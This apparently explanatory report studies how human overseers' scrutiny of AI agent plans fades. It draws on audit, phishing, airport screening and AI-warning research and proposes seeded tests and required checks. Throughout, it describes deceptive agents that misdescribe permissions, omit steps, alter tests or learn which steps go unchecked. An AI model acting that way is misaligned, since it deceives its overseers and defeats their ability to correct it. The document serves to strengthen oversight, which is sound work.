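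Checking less isn't always harmful. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which people chose the best of several options using either a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users visited fewer other websites and did no worse. But in a study by Kim and colleagues, people who answered medical questions with an AI's help checked fewer facts and got fewer answers right than people without it. Whether checking less does harm presumably depends on how often the AI is right and how well people would do by themselves.

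Suppose an overseer could expose any deception in a plan with a two-minute look-up of its permissions. If 1 plan in 100 is deceptive, the overseer would spend 200 minutes, or a little over three hours, on look-ups for each one caught. The judge with 54% hits and 46% false alarms flags about 84 honest plans for each deceptive one, and clearing those at ten minutes each takes 14 hours. Real look-ups won't expose every deception, but even if they exposed only half, they would take less than half as long per deceptive plan caught. A complacent overseer thus gives up look-ups, the faster kind of scrutiny, and may keep the slower kind if merely told to be suspicious.

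### How people check and approve AI work

Yazan and colleagues also ran their own experiment on who checks a chatbot's answers. Their 199 participants each answered six factual questions after seeing a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. They could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress, but the chatbot's answer shown to some participants was a mosquito.

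Some participants checked the answers whatever the question was, and others never did. Their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they already trusted them, mattered more than anything about the answers. They had little reason to make an effort, since they earned only £0.10 per question, and six questions are too few to show habits changing with experience. But if overseers differ as much, an organisation's average rate of checking could be misleading. An average of 50% might mean that everyone checks half the plans, or that half the overseers check every plan and the others check none. Measures to stop scrutiny from fading wouldn't help the overseers who never check, because they don't scrutinise the plans to begin with.

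A warm style also made participants more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. The second AI may not have been the reason, since people who thought to ask one may have differed in other ways. A second AI could also make the same mistakes as the first.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed checked their agents' work but looked for ways to do so with less effort, which the researchers describe as "efficient, not perfect" oversight. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, and tests can catch errors that a tired person would miss. But the researchers cite studies of agents whose code passed its tests but didn't work properly. The shortcut would be especially risky if a deceptive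 agent could write or change the tests.

Anthropic reports that ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but very different habits could produce this figure. If only a few prompts in a hundred deserve refusal, users who refuse that many would produce about the same figure, and so would users who refuse 3% of prompts at random.

Learning, rather than tiredness, could account for the whole drop in Anthropic's commissioned study, from about 17% of dangerous commands stopped early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose a tester starts out thinking that 1 command in 20 is dangerous, and gives this guess as much weight as 20 prompts' worth of experience. After 50 harmless prompts, they would think that 1 in 70 is dangerous. The odds against danger have risen from 19 to 69, or about 3.6 times. With a d′ of 2 and no change in what errors cost, the best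 criterion rises by:

ln 3.6 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.64

A tester who started by catching 17% of dangerous commands would then catch between 5% and 6%, very close to what the study found. A drop this large therefore needn't involve tiredness or carelessness. The match doesn't show that the testers reasoned this way, because nobody measured their d′ or asked what they expected.

To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could truthfully tell testers late in a session that dangerous commands were more common than they had seemed. Testers who had only learned to expect harmless commands should immediately start refusing on weaker evidence and catch more dangerous ones. Tired testers might refuse more commands of every kind but still miss dangerous ones they hadn't read properly.

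## How long an instruction to be suspicious lasts

An adversarial instruction gives overseers a reason to be suspicious once, but each honest plan they read afterwards gives them a small reason to stop. For the instruction to work as well on the 35th plan as on the first, its effect has to last through all the honest plans in between.

Measuring this takes some care. If warned overseers catch less in the afternoon, the instruction hasn't necessarily worn off, because tired overseers would catch less with or without it. What counts is how far they still differ from overseers who never had the instruction:

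share of the effect left = (warned − unwarned, now) ÷ (warned − unwarned, at the start)

Suppose warned overseers look up six permissions per plan in the morning and three in the afternoon, while unwarned overseers look up two and then one. The gap shrinks from four to two, so half of the warning's effect is left. If the unwarned overseers had kept looking up two, only a quarter would be left, even though the warned overseers had behaved the same way.

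Financial auditors are a useful comparison, as are office workers trained to spot fraudulent emails. Employers tell both groups to expect deception, and both then work through long stretches of mostly honest material.

### Auditors who presume dishonesty

Auditors checking a company's accounts depend heavily on what its managers tell them. Auditing standards require auditors to be sceptical, and they need to keep a questioning mindset through every phase of an audit, according to *The Role of the Auditor* (2025) from the Center for Audit Quality, an American body for the profession. This is quite close to a standing adversarial instruction.

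The auditing profession disagrees about what scepticism should mean. *Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Quadackers, Groot and Wright, 2014) compares two views. Under "neutrality", auditors neither believe nor disbelieve managers, while under "presumptive doubt" they assume some dishonesty unless the evidence indicates otherwise. IFAC, the International Federation of Accountants, reports that auditors' scores on a scale of presumptive doubt were the better predictor of their sceptical judgements. But those scores measure how doubtful auditors already were, so they don't show whether an instruction can make a neutral auditor doubtful, or for how long.

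Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015), in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, came closer to testing an instruction. In their experiment, participants in the role of auditors decided how much effort to put into checking managers' reports. Some assessed how honest a manager was being, and others how dishonest. Some also had to rotate, as certain countries require of real auditors. Posner, on a blog of the law firm Cooley, gives the share of audits in which they chose low effort:

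| | Assessing honesty | Assessing dishonesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rotation | 64% | 54% |
| Rotation | 53% | 64% |

Looking for dishonesty made auditors work harder if they didn't have to rotate, but less hard if they did. One possible reason is that only an auditor who stays can use what a thorough check reveals about a manager in the next audit. If so, an adversarial instruction might work better on an overseer who reads one agent's plans for months than on one who gets plans from a different agent every day.

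As IFAC points out, the experiment showed exactly how often managers lied and how often auditors believed them, which company records don't. However, the percentages compare working arrangements, not early and late audits, so they can't show whether looking for dishonesty became less effective with repetition. The exact figures also deserve some caution because Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2024) published a one-page correction to the paper.

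What auditors hear about fraud risk during planning can affect how sceptical they are when they start checking. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* (Payne and Ramsay, 2005) reports that professional auditors led to expect a low risk of fraud were less sceptical than those who knew nothing about the risk, who were less sceptical than those led to expect a moderate or high risk. So an organisation that labels some plans "low risk" may reduce scrutiny of them more than if it had given them no label.

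Payne and Ramsay also found that junior staff were more sceptical than their seniors. Years of working with mostly honest clients may make auditors less sceptical, although experienced auditors may also have learned which oddities to ignore.

Some audit firms measure their staff's general scepticism with a questionnaire, tell them their scores, and prompt the low scorers to be more sceptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey tested this practice in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms’ Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*. Their participants filled in the questionnaire and, a week later, examined two simulated cases in which a customer's account of what it owed didn't match the company's books. Hearing their scores led participants to take more sceptical actions, but didn't make their judgements of the cases more accurate. The prompt improved their accuracy without leading them to take more sceptical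 actions.

This result is encouraging for short instructions, because the prompt seems to have made people's doubts more accurate as well as more numerous. But the week-long gap was between the questionnaire and the task, so the result isn't evidence that a prompt's effect lasts a week. The questionnaire didn't predict who behaved sceptically, which suggests that an organisation couldn't avoid the problem by using such a test to pick its overseers.

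IFAC describes other prompts that make auditors more sceptical, such as having them think about their profession's norms and values. This doesn't show how long the effect lasts either.

A fruitless search may reduce scepticism afterwards. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* reports three experiments on what its researchers call costly scepticism, meaning doubt that was appropriate but took extra work and found no error. Auditors rewarded for it could become less sensitive to warning signs in later tasks. The researchers think the auditors saw the reward as luck and then avoided further risk. Almost all of an overseer's suspicion will be costly in this sense, because nearly every odd step turns out to be harmless. Levine would also expect overseers' suspicion to fade after fruitless searches, though for a different reason.

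### What remains of phishing training after months

Phishing messages seem to come from a trustworthy sender but are designed to make people click a harmful link, open a dangerous file or give away a password. Many employers train staff to recognise them, and researchers have tracked the results for months.

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, studied a German public office whose staff attended a compulsory tutorial of three to four hours. It covered phishing along with passwords and general security. Volunteers then judged 20 pictures of emails, half of them phishing. Different people took the test at each point, so practice can't explain the results:

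| Time of test | People tested | d′ | Share of the gain left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | |
| Just after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months later | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months later | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months later | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months later | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

The last column follows from the d′ values. At four months, for example, it is (1.60 − 1.11) ÷ (2.13 − 1.11), or 48%.

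Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the tutorial's effect wore off after six months, because staff then no longer did significantly better than before it. But the groups were small, and the difference between the four-month and six-month results could easily be due to chance. People tested after a year did about as well as those tested after four months. It is safer to conclude that more than half of the gain disappeared within four months and that the rest may have lasted much longer.

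The tutorial also improved d′ without clearly changing the criterion, whereas suspicion alone tends to shift the criterion without improving d′. Staff had learned to check where a link really led, and knowing how to look up a role's permissions would help an overseer in the same way.

After six months, some staff received a short reminder instead of a second tutorial. Those who worked through two interactive examples had a d′ of 1.73 immediately afterwards. They were also readier to call any email phishing, with a criterion of −0.43, compared with 0.12 for staff tested before the tutorial. Six months later, the 12 whom the researchers could trace had a d′ of 1.96. This was clearly better than before the tutorial, but the group was too small to show that it did better than colleagues who had never had a reminder.

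In all these tests, researchers told staff to look for phishing, and half the emails were phishing. The results show how well staff could still spot phishing when asked, but not whether they would think of deception during ordinary work. To test that, researchers have to send fake phishing emails to people busy with something else.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Each had to complete security training once a year, on different dates, so in any month some had just finished it and others had done it long before. Recent training made no detectable difference to whether people clicked on phishing links. The odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998 for every 30 days since the training, so if anything they fell slightly over time.

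A flat line like this could mean that the training had a lasting effect, no effect, or one that disappeared within days, before it could affect many of the monthly tests. Ho and colleagues had no comparison group without annual training. Still, a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because 56% of employees in their study clicked on at least one fake email in eight months, and hundreds who had avoided the first seven clicked on the eighth.

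The hospital also tested training that appeared as soon as someone clicked. Employees who got the training clicked on later emails 1.7 percentage points less often than those who saw only an error page. The choice of email mattered far more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% clicking on one about holiday policy.

Employees hardly read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. They apparently lacked interest from the start rather than losing it through repetition, since they completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

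If people don't read the lesson, any benefit must come from something else. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) sent three fake phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a company. Some employees who clicked got training material, and others got only a warning that failing again would have consequences. The warning worked at least as well as the training material. Lain and colleagues conclude that training helps by periodically reminding people of the threat, and that phishing is more a problem of attention than of knowledge.

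This is some of the best evidence that a bare warning can have an effect beyond the day someone reads it. The effect apparently lasted from one test email to the next, a gap of no more than a few weeks. But these employees had just fallen for a fake email, and "You were fooled this morning" is a much stronger message than "someone may try to fool you". An adversarial instruction resembles only the weaker message.

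A reminder can also backfire. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 801 employees who were shown a training page after clicking later fell for at least one more phishing email, compared with 647 who weren't shown one. Lain and colleagues discuss one possible explanation, that some employees mistook the page for a company system protecting them from real attacks. Overseers could similarly take a notice about deceptive plans as a sign that someone else is catching those plans.

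More frequent training may do better. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees for a year and reports that fake emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. About 70% of those who fell for one email never did so again, but this is weak evidence that they learned from the mistake. The employees received about ten emails each, and by the end roughly 4% of emails succeeded. Someone who learned nothing and had a 4.1% chance of clicking on each of eight further emails would still avoid them all 72% of the time.

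The 52% reduction is harder to dismiss, but emails can become easier over the course of a study. Ho and colleagues therefore insist on comparison with an untrained group, and the researchers acknowledge that their own design didn't remove every such confound. Even if the whole reduction is real, it came from repeated tests with feedback rather than a single instruction.

The phishing studies suggest that knowledge of how to check can last for months but that people don't reliably think to use it. An instruction to be suspicious gives people little of that knowledge on its own, so an organisation has no good reason to expect its effects to last as long as the German tutorial's.

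### Warnings about AI

A warning can immediately change how people respond to an AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans and a preregistered main prediction. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial, and discussed it with ChatGPT in three rounds. The researchers had told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful.

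Just before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. The strongest version added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief then fell as follows, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement | Loss of persuasion |
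| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.20 | |
| Milder warning of bias against the participant's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strongest warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The margin of error puts the 28% between 16% and 40%. The strongest warning also cut the share of participants who abandoned their belief altogether, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

Warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more than the others. But they already held a view and had a political reason to defend it. An organisation would probably want the same effort from its overseers, but a warning may not provoke it, because an overseer usually has no prior opinion about step 22.

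The warning also made participants less accurate, because ChatGPT was arguing for the view that economists accept. The warning gave them a reason to distrust the source but no way to check the argument. An overseer given the same kind of warning might resist good plans as readily as bad ones.

Participants read the warning, had one short conversation, and then answered the questions. They were still more likely than others to call ChatGPT biased after the conversation, so the belief lasted that long, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would have lasted until the next day. An overseer would have finished reviewing perhaps one plan in the time the experiment took.

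An organisation could repeat the warning, for instance by placing it above every plan, but people probably wouldn't keep reading it. Anthropic's users stop paying attention to repeated permission prompts, and Ho and colleagues cite work on security fatigue from too many warnings or reminders. If an overseer reads 40 honest plans in a day, the warning is also a false alarm every time, which gives the overseer a fair reason to ignore it. An experiment that gives one warning before one conversation can't measure how quickly that would happen.

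Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, told human auditors that half of the research records they might see were sabotaged. The chance that an auditor rated a sabotaged record more suspicious than an honest one was 51% after 30 minutes and 59% after 90, not clearly better than guessing. The auditors' performance didn't fade, but the study wasn't designed to test for fading, and asking them every half hour how suspicious they were would have reminded them of possible sabotage.

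People can stay critical of a document for much longer. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on one argument that a Google model couldn't do severe harm by scheming. They found new concerns that affected what the argument could support. But their method kept giving them critical work to do, such as listing objections to each claim and building the case against it. They also had months for one document, while the overseer has 12 minutes per plan.

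### A legal duty to remain aware

European law already relies on people staying aware of a risk over time. Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The duty concerns over-reliance rather than deception. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

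The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for many of them, so an organisation should check which date now applies to its kind of system. Many organisations won't fall under the duty at all, since the Commission estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the market are high-risk.

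Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to tell people that automation bias exists. They argue that the law should require measures that make the bias less likely. The phishing research supports their argument, because employees at the hospital kept clicking on phishing emails despite receiving many notices.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act puts the duty on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the right ones. Automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The company that builds an AI system can design its screens and instructions, but the employer decides that someone should read 40 plans a day. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act can plausibly extend the duty to employers, although its text doesn't mention automation bias among employers' obligations.

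Overseers who are pushed too far toward suspicion might discount good advice from an AI, which Laux and Ruschemeier point out could harm the people affected by the decisions. A provider that wants to comply may still prefer overseers who reject too much, because the consequences fall mostly on the employer.

The duty is also hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad approval seldom shows whether the overseer relied too much on the AI or made an ordinary mistake. For many decisions, nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could examine the conditions of the work, including time stamps that might reveal a lack of attention. Such an examination seems more useful than asking overseers whether they felt aware.

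### An experiment that would measure it

None of these studies tracked how an adversarial instruction affected overseers' reading over a working day or several weeks. The audit experiments compared instructions, the phishing studies mostly counted clicks, and the persuasion experiment ended after one conversation. An experiment on plan review could fill much of this gap.

Suppose researchers recruit 360 people who know the systems that the plans would change. Each reads 40 plans a day for five days and can approve, question or stop each plan, with a short reason. On Monday morning the researchers give each person one of three instructions, chosen at random:

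- **Ordinary:** decide whether the agent should carry out the plan.
- **Careful:** do the same, but remember that the plan may contain serious mistakes.
- **Adversarial:** do the same, but remember that the author may be trying to deceive you.

The careful group is a control because any warning might make people read more closely. If the adversarial group did no better than the careful group, mentioning deception would have added nothing.

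In each group, half the readers get two deceptive plans a day and the other half get ten. Nobody learns the base rate. Readers find out whether a plan was honest only if they question or stop it, which is roughly what happens at work.

The researchers write an honest version of every deceptive plan. For example, "assign the billing role" gives the agent the read-only access it needs in the honest version and full control in the deceptive one. Each reader sees only one version of a plan, so hits and false alarms come from closely matched plans. The honest versions are odd enough to produce some false alarms, since changes in d′ and c are hard to separate without them. The deceptive plans misdescribe a permission, contradict an earlier step, or leave out a step that matters.

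Each day also includes a few honest technical mistakes and one obvious danger, such as a step that sends customers' passwords to an unknown server. Every plan appears equally often early and late in the day across readers.

Software logs how long each step is on the screen, when a reader goes back to an earlier step, and which records they open. Going back from step 22 to check a promise in step 4 is better evidence of reading than time on screen. The researchers never ask readers whether a plan is honest, since the question would trigger suspicion. Instead, they count how often readers mention deception in the reasons they give.

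With 60 readers for each combination of instruction and base rate, those who get two deceptive plans a day would read 600 in total. About 150 of these would fall in the first quarter of a day and 150 in the last. If readers caught 60% early and 45% late, the standard error of the difference would be about:

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 150 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.057

The fall of 15 points is 2.6 times as large, so the researchers would probably detect it, although differences between readers would make the estimate somewhat less certain. Comparing the falls in two groups would be harder. Counting look-ups and look-backs would help because readers can make them on every plan, honest or not, which gives 12,000 plans per combination instead of 600.

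The truth-default, the vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect should each leave a different pattern:

| | Return to the truth-default | Vigilance decrement | Prevalence effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When misses increase | As searches find nothing, with no recovery overnight | Through each day, with recovery by morning | Over the week, mainly with two deceptive plans a day |
| Look-ups and look-backs | Fall to the level of the other groups | Fall late in the day in every group | Continue at first, but readers excuse what they find |
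| Reading time per step | Fairly steady | Shorter or more erratic late in the day | Fairly steady, then shorter as readers stop searching sooner |
| Blatant dangers | Still caught | Sometimes missed | Still caught |
| d′ and c | Fewer deceptive plans caught, because readers no longer gather the evidence | d′ seems to fall and c rises | c rises and d′ holds until look-ups decline |

The first and last of these patterns could look alike by Friday, because readers in both cases might have stopped opening records. To tell them apart, the researchers could split the adversarial group into three at Friday lunchtime. They would repeat the original instruction to one part and tell another, truthfully, that deceptive plans will be more common that afternoon. They would interrupt the third for just as long about something unrelated, because Mackworth's telephone call may have worked only by interrupting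 people.

If readers resumed their look-ups after the instruction was repeated but not after the unrelated interruption, they had probably stopped thinking about deception. If only the news about the base rate made a difference, they had more likely learned to expect honesty. If any interruption helped, the problem was more likely inattention.

A week-long study with paid volunteers would still be easier than the real job, since nobody loses control of an account when a volunteer approves a bad plan. But an organisation could learn from it how long the instruction's effect lasts. If the adversarial group still opened more records than the careful group on Friday, one instruction a week might be enough. If the gap had closed by Monday lunchtime, an instruction in the training manual would have almost no effect on how overseers read plans on Tuesday.

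## Ways to keep scrutiny going through a long review

An instruction to be suspicious may wear off, so an organisation needs measures that work even when overseers are no longer suspicious. It can show them deceptive plans often enough that they keep expecting more, limit how long they read, require specific checks, or add another reader. All of these take time, and some take so much that overseers could rush through the real plans.

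### Seeded tests

Real bombs and guns rarely turn up in airport baggage. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds pictures of prohibited items to the X-ray images of some bags, usually 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was one of these pictures. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added picture. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to similar suggestions often made for radar operators and industrial inspectors before airport screening existed.

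Seeded tests mainly counteract the expectation that deception is rare. They may also help attention, since the performance of Mackworth's watchers didn't decline when they were told over a loudspeaker about their hits and misses. Each planted fake that is revealed also reminds people that deception is possible.

Wolfe and colleagues tested a more concentrated version by inserting a short burst of images halfway through a long search for rare targets. Half the images in the burst contained a target, and people learned after each answer whether they were right. They missed fewer rare targets afterward. Caruso and colleagues explain that people use the burst to estimate how common targets are, so they stay more willing to report one. Feedback should probably be limited to the tests, since feedback on every item tends to make people less willing to report a target when targets are rare.

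*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared giving tests in a burst with scattering them through the work. In the study, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped students find more of the real targets, and scattering them worked about as well as a burst. Students also took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no target. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, which Becker and colleagues take as a sign of better sensitivity. But when false alarms are this rare, a looser criterion for reporting a T can easily look like better sensitivity.

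The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra displays. Eye-tracking suggested that students looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most, but didn't search more of the display. An organisation that plants only misdescribed permissions might therefore teach overseers to look for permissions without making them better at noticing a missing step.

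### How many seeded plans an overseer would need

Suppose the overseer with a d′ of 2 reads 40 real plans a day, 1 in 100 of them deceptive, and flags about as many plans as they expect to be deceptive. Adding four seeded deceptive plans a day would raise the share of deceptive plans to 4.4 in 44, or 10%. If the overseer comes to expect that rate, c falls from 1.46 to about 0.72, and the share of deceptive plans caught rises from 32% to 61%.

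Reading the seeded plans takes 48 minutes a day, at 12 minutes each. The overseer also flags about 1.4 more honest plans a day, which take another 14 minutes to clear. In a month of 20 working days, the overseer would catch about five of the eight real deceptive plans instead of two or three, and each extra catch would take roughly nine hours.

Finding out whether the overseer gets worse during the day takes far more tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, at the usual 5% level of significance, the number is roughly:

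seeded plans in each half of the day = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the hit rates in the morning and afternoon. If detection falls from 80% to 60%, the organisation needs about 80 seeded plans in each half, or 160 altogether:

| Seeded plans a day | Working days needed | Extra reading a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80 | 24 minutes |
| 4 | 40 | 48 minutes |
| 8 | 20 | 96 minutes |

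Even a drop in one overseer's catch rate from 80% to 20% would take about 14 seeded plans, or nearly three hours of reading, to detect in a single day. No practical number of tests can therefore show that one overseer is doing worse on a particular afternoon. Ten overseers taking four tests a day each would produce 160 results in four days, enough to show that the team as a whole gets worse after lunch.

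Airports can test screeners much more often because looking at a bag takes seconds. An organisation could also test its overseers more often by inserting one false step into a real plan, which is closer to what airports do. If reading the step and then rechecking the plan without it took about two and a half minutes, four tests would take ten minutes a day instead of 48. But if the software failed to remove the false step before the agent acted on the plan, the test could cause the harm that the overseer is there to prevent.

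In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests measure anything useful, using about 1.2 million of them taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Screeners who did better on the inserted pictures were also more likely to catch covert testers carrying real prohibited items. For each standard deviation higher a screener scored on the pictures, the odds of catching the tester were nearly one and a half times as high.

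About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, which took an average of 214 tests. If the same numbers held for plans, an overseer with four tests a day would need about 11 working weeks before a manager could fairly order retraining. Easy tests raise the number needed. As screeners' hit rates rose towards 90% and beyond, a reliability of 0.7 took about twice as many tests (189 instead of 93), probably because most people were now doing well.

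Screeners caught a larger share of the inserted pictures than of the real items, so a high score can overstate how well they detect real threats. Some pictures look artificial, and screeners may learn to recognise them. They may also assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it inserted nothing. An overseer who finds a seeded step could likewise relax for the rest of the plan. The airport's system also didn't record false alarms properly, so its scores can't be used to tell whether a screener is skilled or just quick to raise an alarm. To separate the two, an organisation would also have to seed some odd but honest plans.

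### Breaks, rotation and shorter batches

Breaks are a remedy for failing attention. EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images before they take a ten-minute break or rotate to another job, such as searching bags by hand. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes two studies that give reason to question the limit.

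In one laboratory study, 71 professional screeners inspected images of bags for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and others took none. Neither group got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones, and breaks did not affect detection. Screeners without breaks reported more distress, which could matter over months.

The laboratory study also suggests why breaks won't change what people expect. Researchers told the screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners' criterion shifted mainly after 20 minutes of experiencing that rate, and breaks didn't prevent the shift. An overseer who has learned from hundreds of plans to expect honesty will presumably still expect it after a break.

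In Buser's other study, which lasted four months at a working airport, screeners got worse over time only when bags came quickly. Those allowed to work for up to an hour could stop whenever they felt tired. They stopped after about 35 minutes on average, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if they had been required to keep going.

The workload therefore matters as much as the break. If an overseer followed the airport schedule, an eight-hour day would contain only 320 minutes of reading, enough for about 27 plans at 12 minutes each. If the organisation still expected 40, the overseer would have eight minutes per plan. The breaks could then create the high load under which screeners got worse. Rotation wastes less time if the overseer's other work is useful, such as investigating plans that colleagues have flagged.

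It's hard to say how short a batch of plans should be, because a screener in the field study looked at about 200 images in 35 minutes, while an overseer would read about three plans in that time. A break between plans is probably better than one partway through a plan, because an overseer who returns at step 22 may have forgotten a promise made in step 4.

### Checks that overseers have to carry out

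A form can require work that nobody can produce without checking the plan. This should help with the truth-default, because the overseer checks the plan without having to become suspicious first. Ticking a box is much less likely to help, since people watching a pointer still got worse at it even when they pressed a key for every ordinary jump.

Forcing people to look longer or more widely has a poor record too. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts to reduce the prevalence effect, including showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at and splitting each display in half. Making people wait before they answered has had mixed results. Reviewers whose screen locks for 12 minutes may therefore spend most of that time waiting rather than reading.

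Changing the question worked better. When Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was there, the prevalence effect disappeared. But people had to choose an item from every display, and the effect came back when Gillies and Kosovicheva then asked whether the chosen item really was a target.

In plan review, the overseer could base that final decision on a record. For every plan, the overseer would pick the step most likely to hide something and look it up, however innocent it seemed. If the overseer could judge single steps with a d′ of 2, the deceptive step would look worse than the other 29 about half the time, so the look-ups would catch about half of the deceptive plans. An overseer who flags only as many plans as seem to be deceptive catches 32%. The estimate for look-ups assumes that checking the deceptive step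 always exposes the deception, so the real benefit would be smaller. At two minutes each, the look-ups would add 80 minutes of work a day.

Narrow questions can also help reviewers judge honesty. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, ran nine studies on judging statements by only the most informative sign. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* reports three later experiments in which people who judged statements by their level of detail did better than people who judged them however they liked. Language models produce detail easily, so a better sign to use with them is whether a permission matches its record.

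Two other checks are promising, although the case for them is inferred from how people read, not from trials on plans. In one, the overseer reads only the task description and lists what a safe plan would contain before opening the plan. For the database move, the list might include deleting the temporary account, which would make it easy to see if the plan left that step out. The order matters because someone who has already read the word "temporary" may assume the account will be deleted without noticing that the plan never says so. Three minutes per list would add two hours to the day. Reusing lists for common tasks would save most of that time, but an agent that had seen the lists could learn which steps nobody checks.

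In the other, the software hides the rest of the plan at three random points and asks the overseer what comes next. An inattentive overseer will struggle to answer, so the answers would reveal lapses without any seeded plans. An overseer surprised by the next step would also have a reason to ask why it is there. At 30 seconds each, the predictions would take an hour a day. They wouldn't help with a deceptive step that looks exactly like the one the overseer expected.

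### Questions with answers that an overseer can check

Questioning can help an overseer who has noticed something odd but can't tell what it means. However, *Active Deception Detection* (2014) reports that merely asking questions gives about the same accuracy as watching. Levine's *Deception and Deception Detection* describes a "probing effect", in which people become more inclined to believe someone who has answered questions, but no more accurate. An overseer who asks "Are you sure about step 22?" and gets a fluent reply may approve the plan with more confidence without having judged it any better.

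The choice of questions strongly affects how accurately people detect lies. *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) reports six studies on whether questions draw out answers that help separate honest people from liars. Good questions raised judges' accuracy above 70% in the first three. In the last, accuracy ranged from 32% to 73% depending on the questions. A judge who is right 32% of the time could reach 68% by reversing every verdict, so the answers to the bad questions were informative, but judges misread them. In two of the studies, this happened to federal investigators but not to students, so experience isn't a reliable protection.

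In *Deception detection and question effects*, Levine (2023) repeated the test with 81 South Korean students who watched interviews in English. Poor questions again pushed accuracy down to about 30%, while good ones raised it only to 65%. Judging in a foreign language may have led the students to rely more on how speakers came across.

Experts who could ask whatever they liked were the most accurate. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert judged all 33 interviews correctly, and five others were right in 97.8% of 89 interviews about cheating. Students who only watched recordings of these interviews were right 79% and 94% of the time, respectively. This suggests that much of the skill lies in drawing out informative answers, so one good questioner could help several overseers who read the exchange.

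Levine's *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (2022) advises people to investigate first, then ask open questions whose answers they can check. They can also withhold what they have found to see whether the other person contradicts it. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) reports that accuracy reached 85% with this method.

The people questioned in all of these studies were human, so using the method on an AI is an extrapolation. The overseer could look up the billing role, find that it gives full control, and then ask the agent, "What will this account be able to change?" If the agent answers "nothing, it can only read", the answer conflicts with the record. "Is this step safe?" is a poor question because an honest agent and a deceptive one would both say yes.

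A false answer still wouldn't prove deception. Suppose that 1 plan in 100 is deceptive, and that deceptive agents would give a false answer 60% of the time, while honest ones would give one by mistake 3% of the time. A false answer then raises the probability of deception from 1% to about 17%, so most false answers would be honest mistakes. The overseer should stop the plan anyway, because even an honest agent shouldn't have an account if it doesn't know what the account can do.

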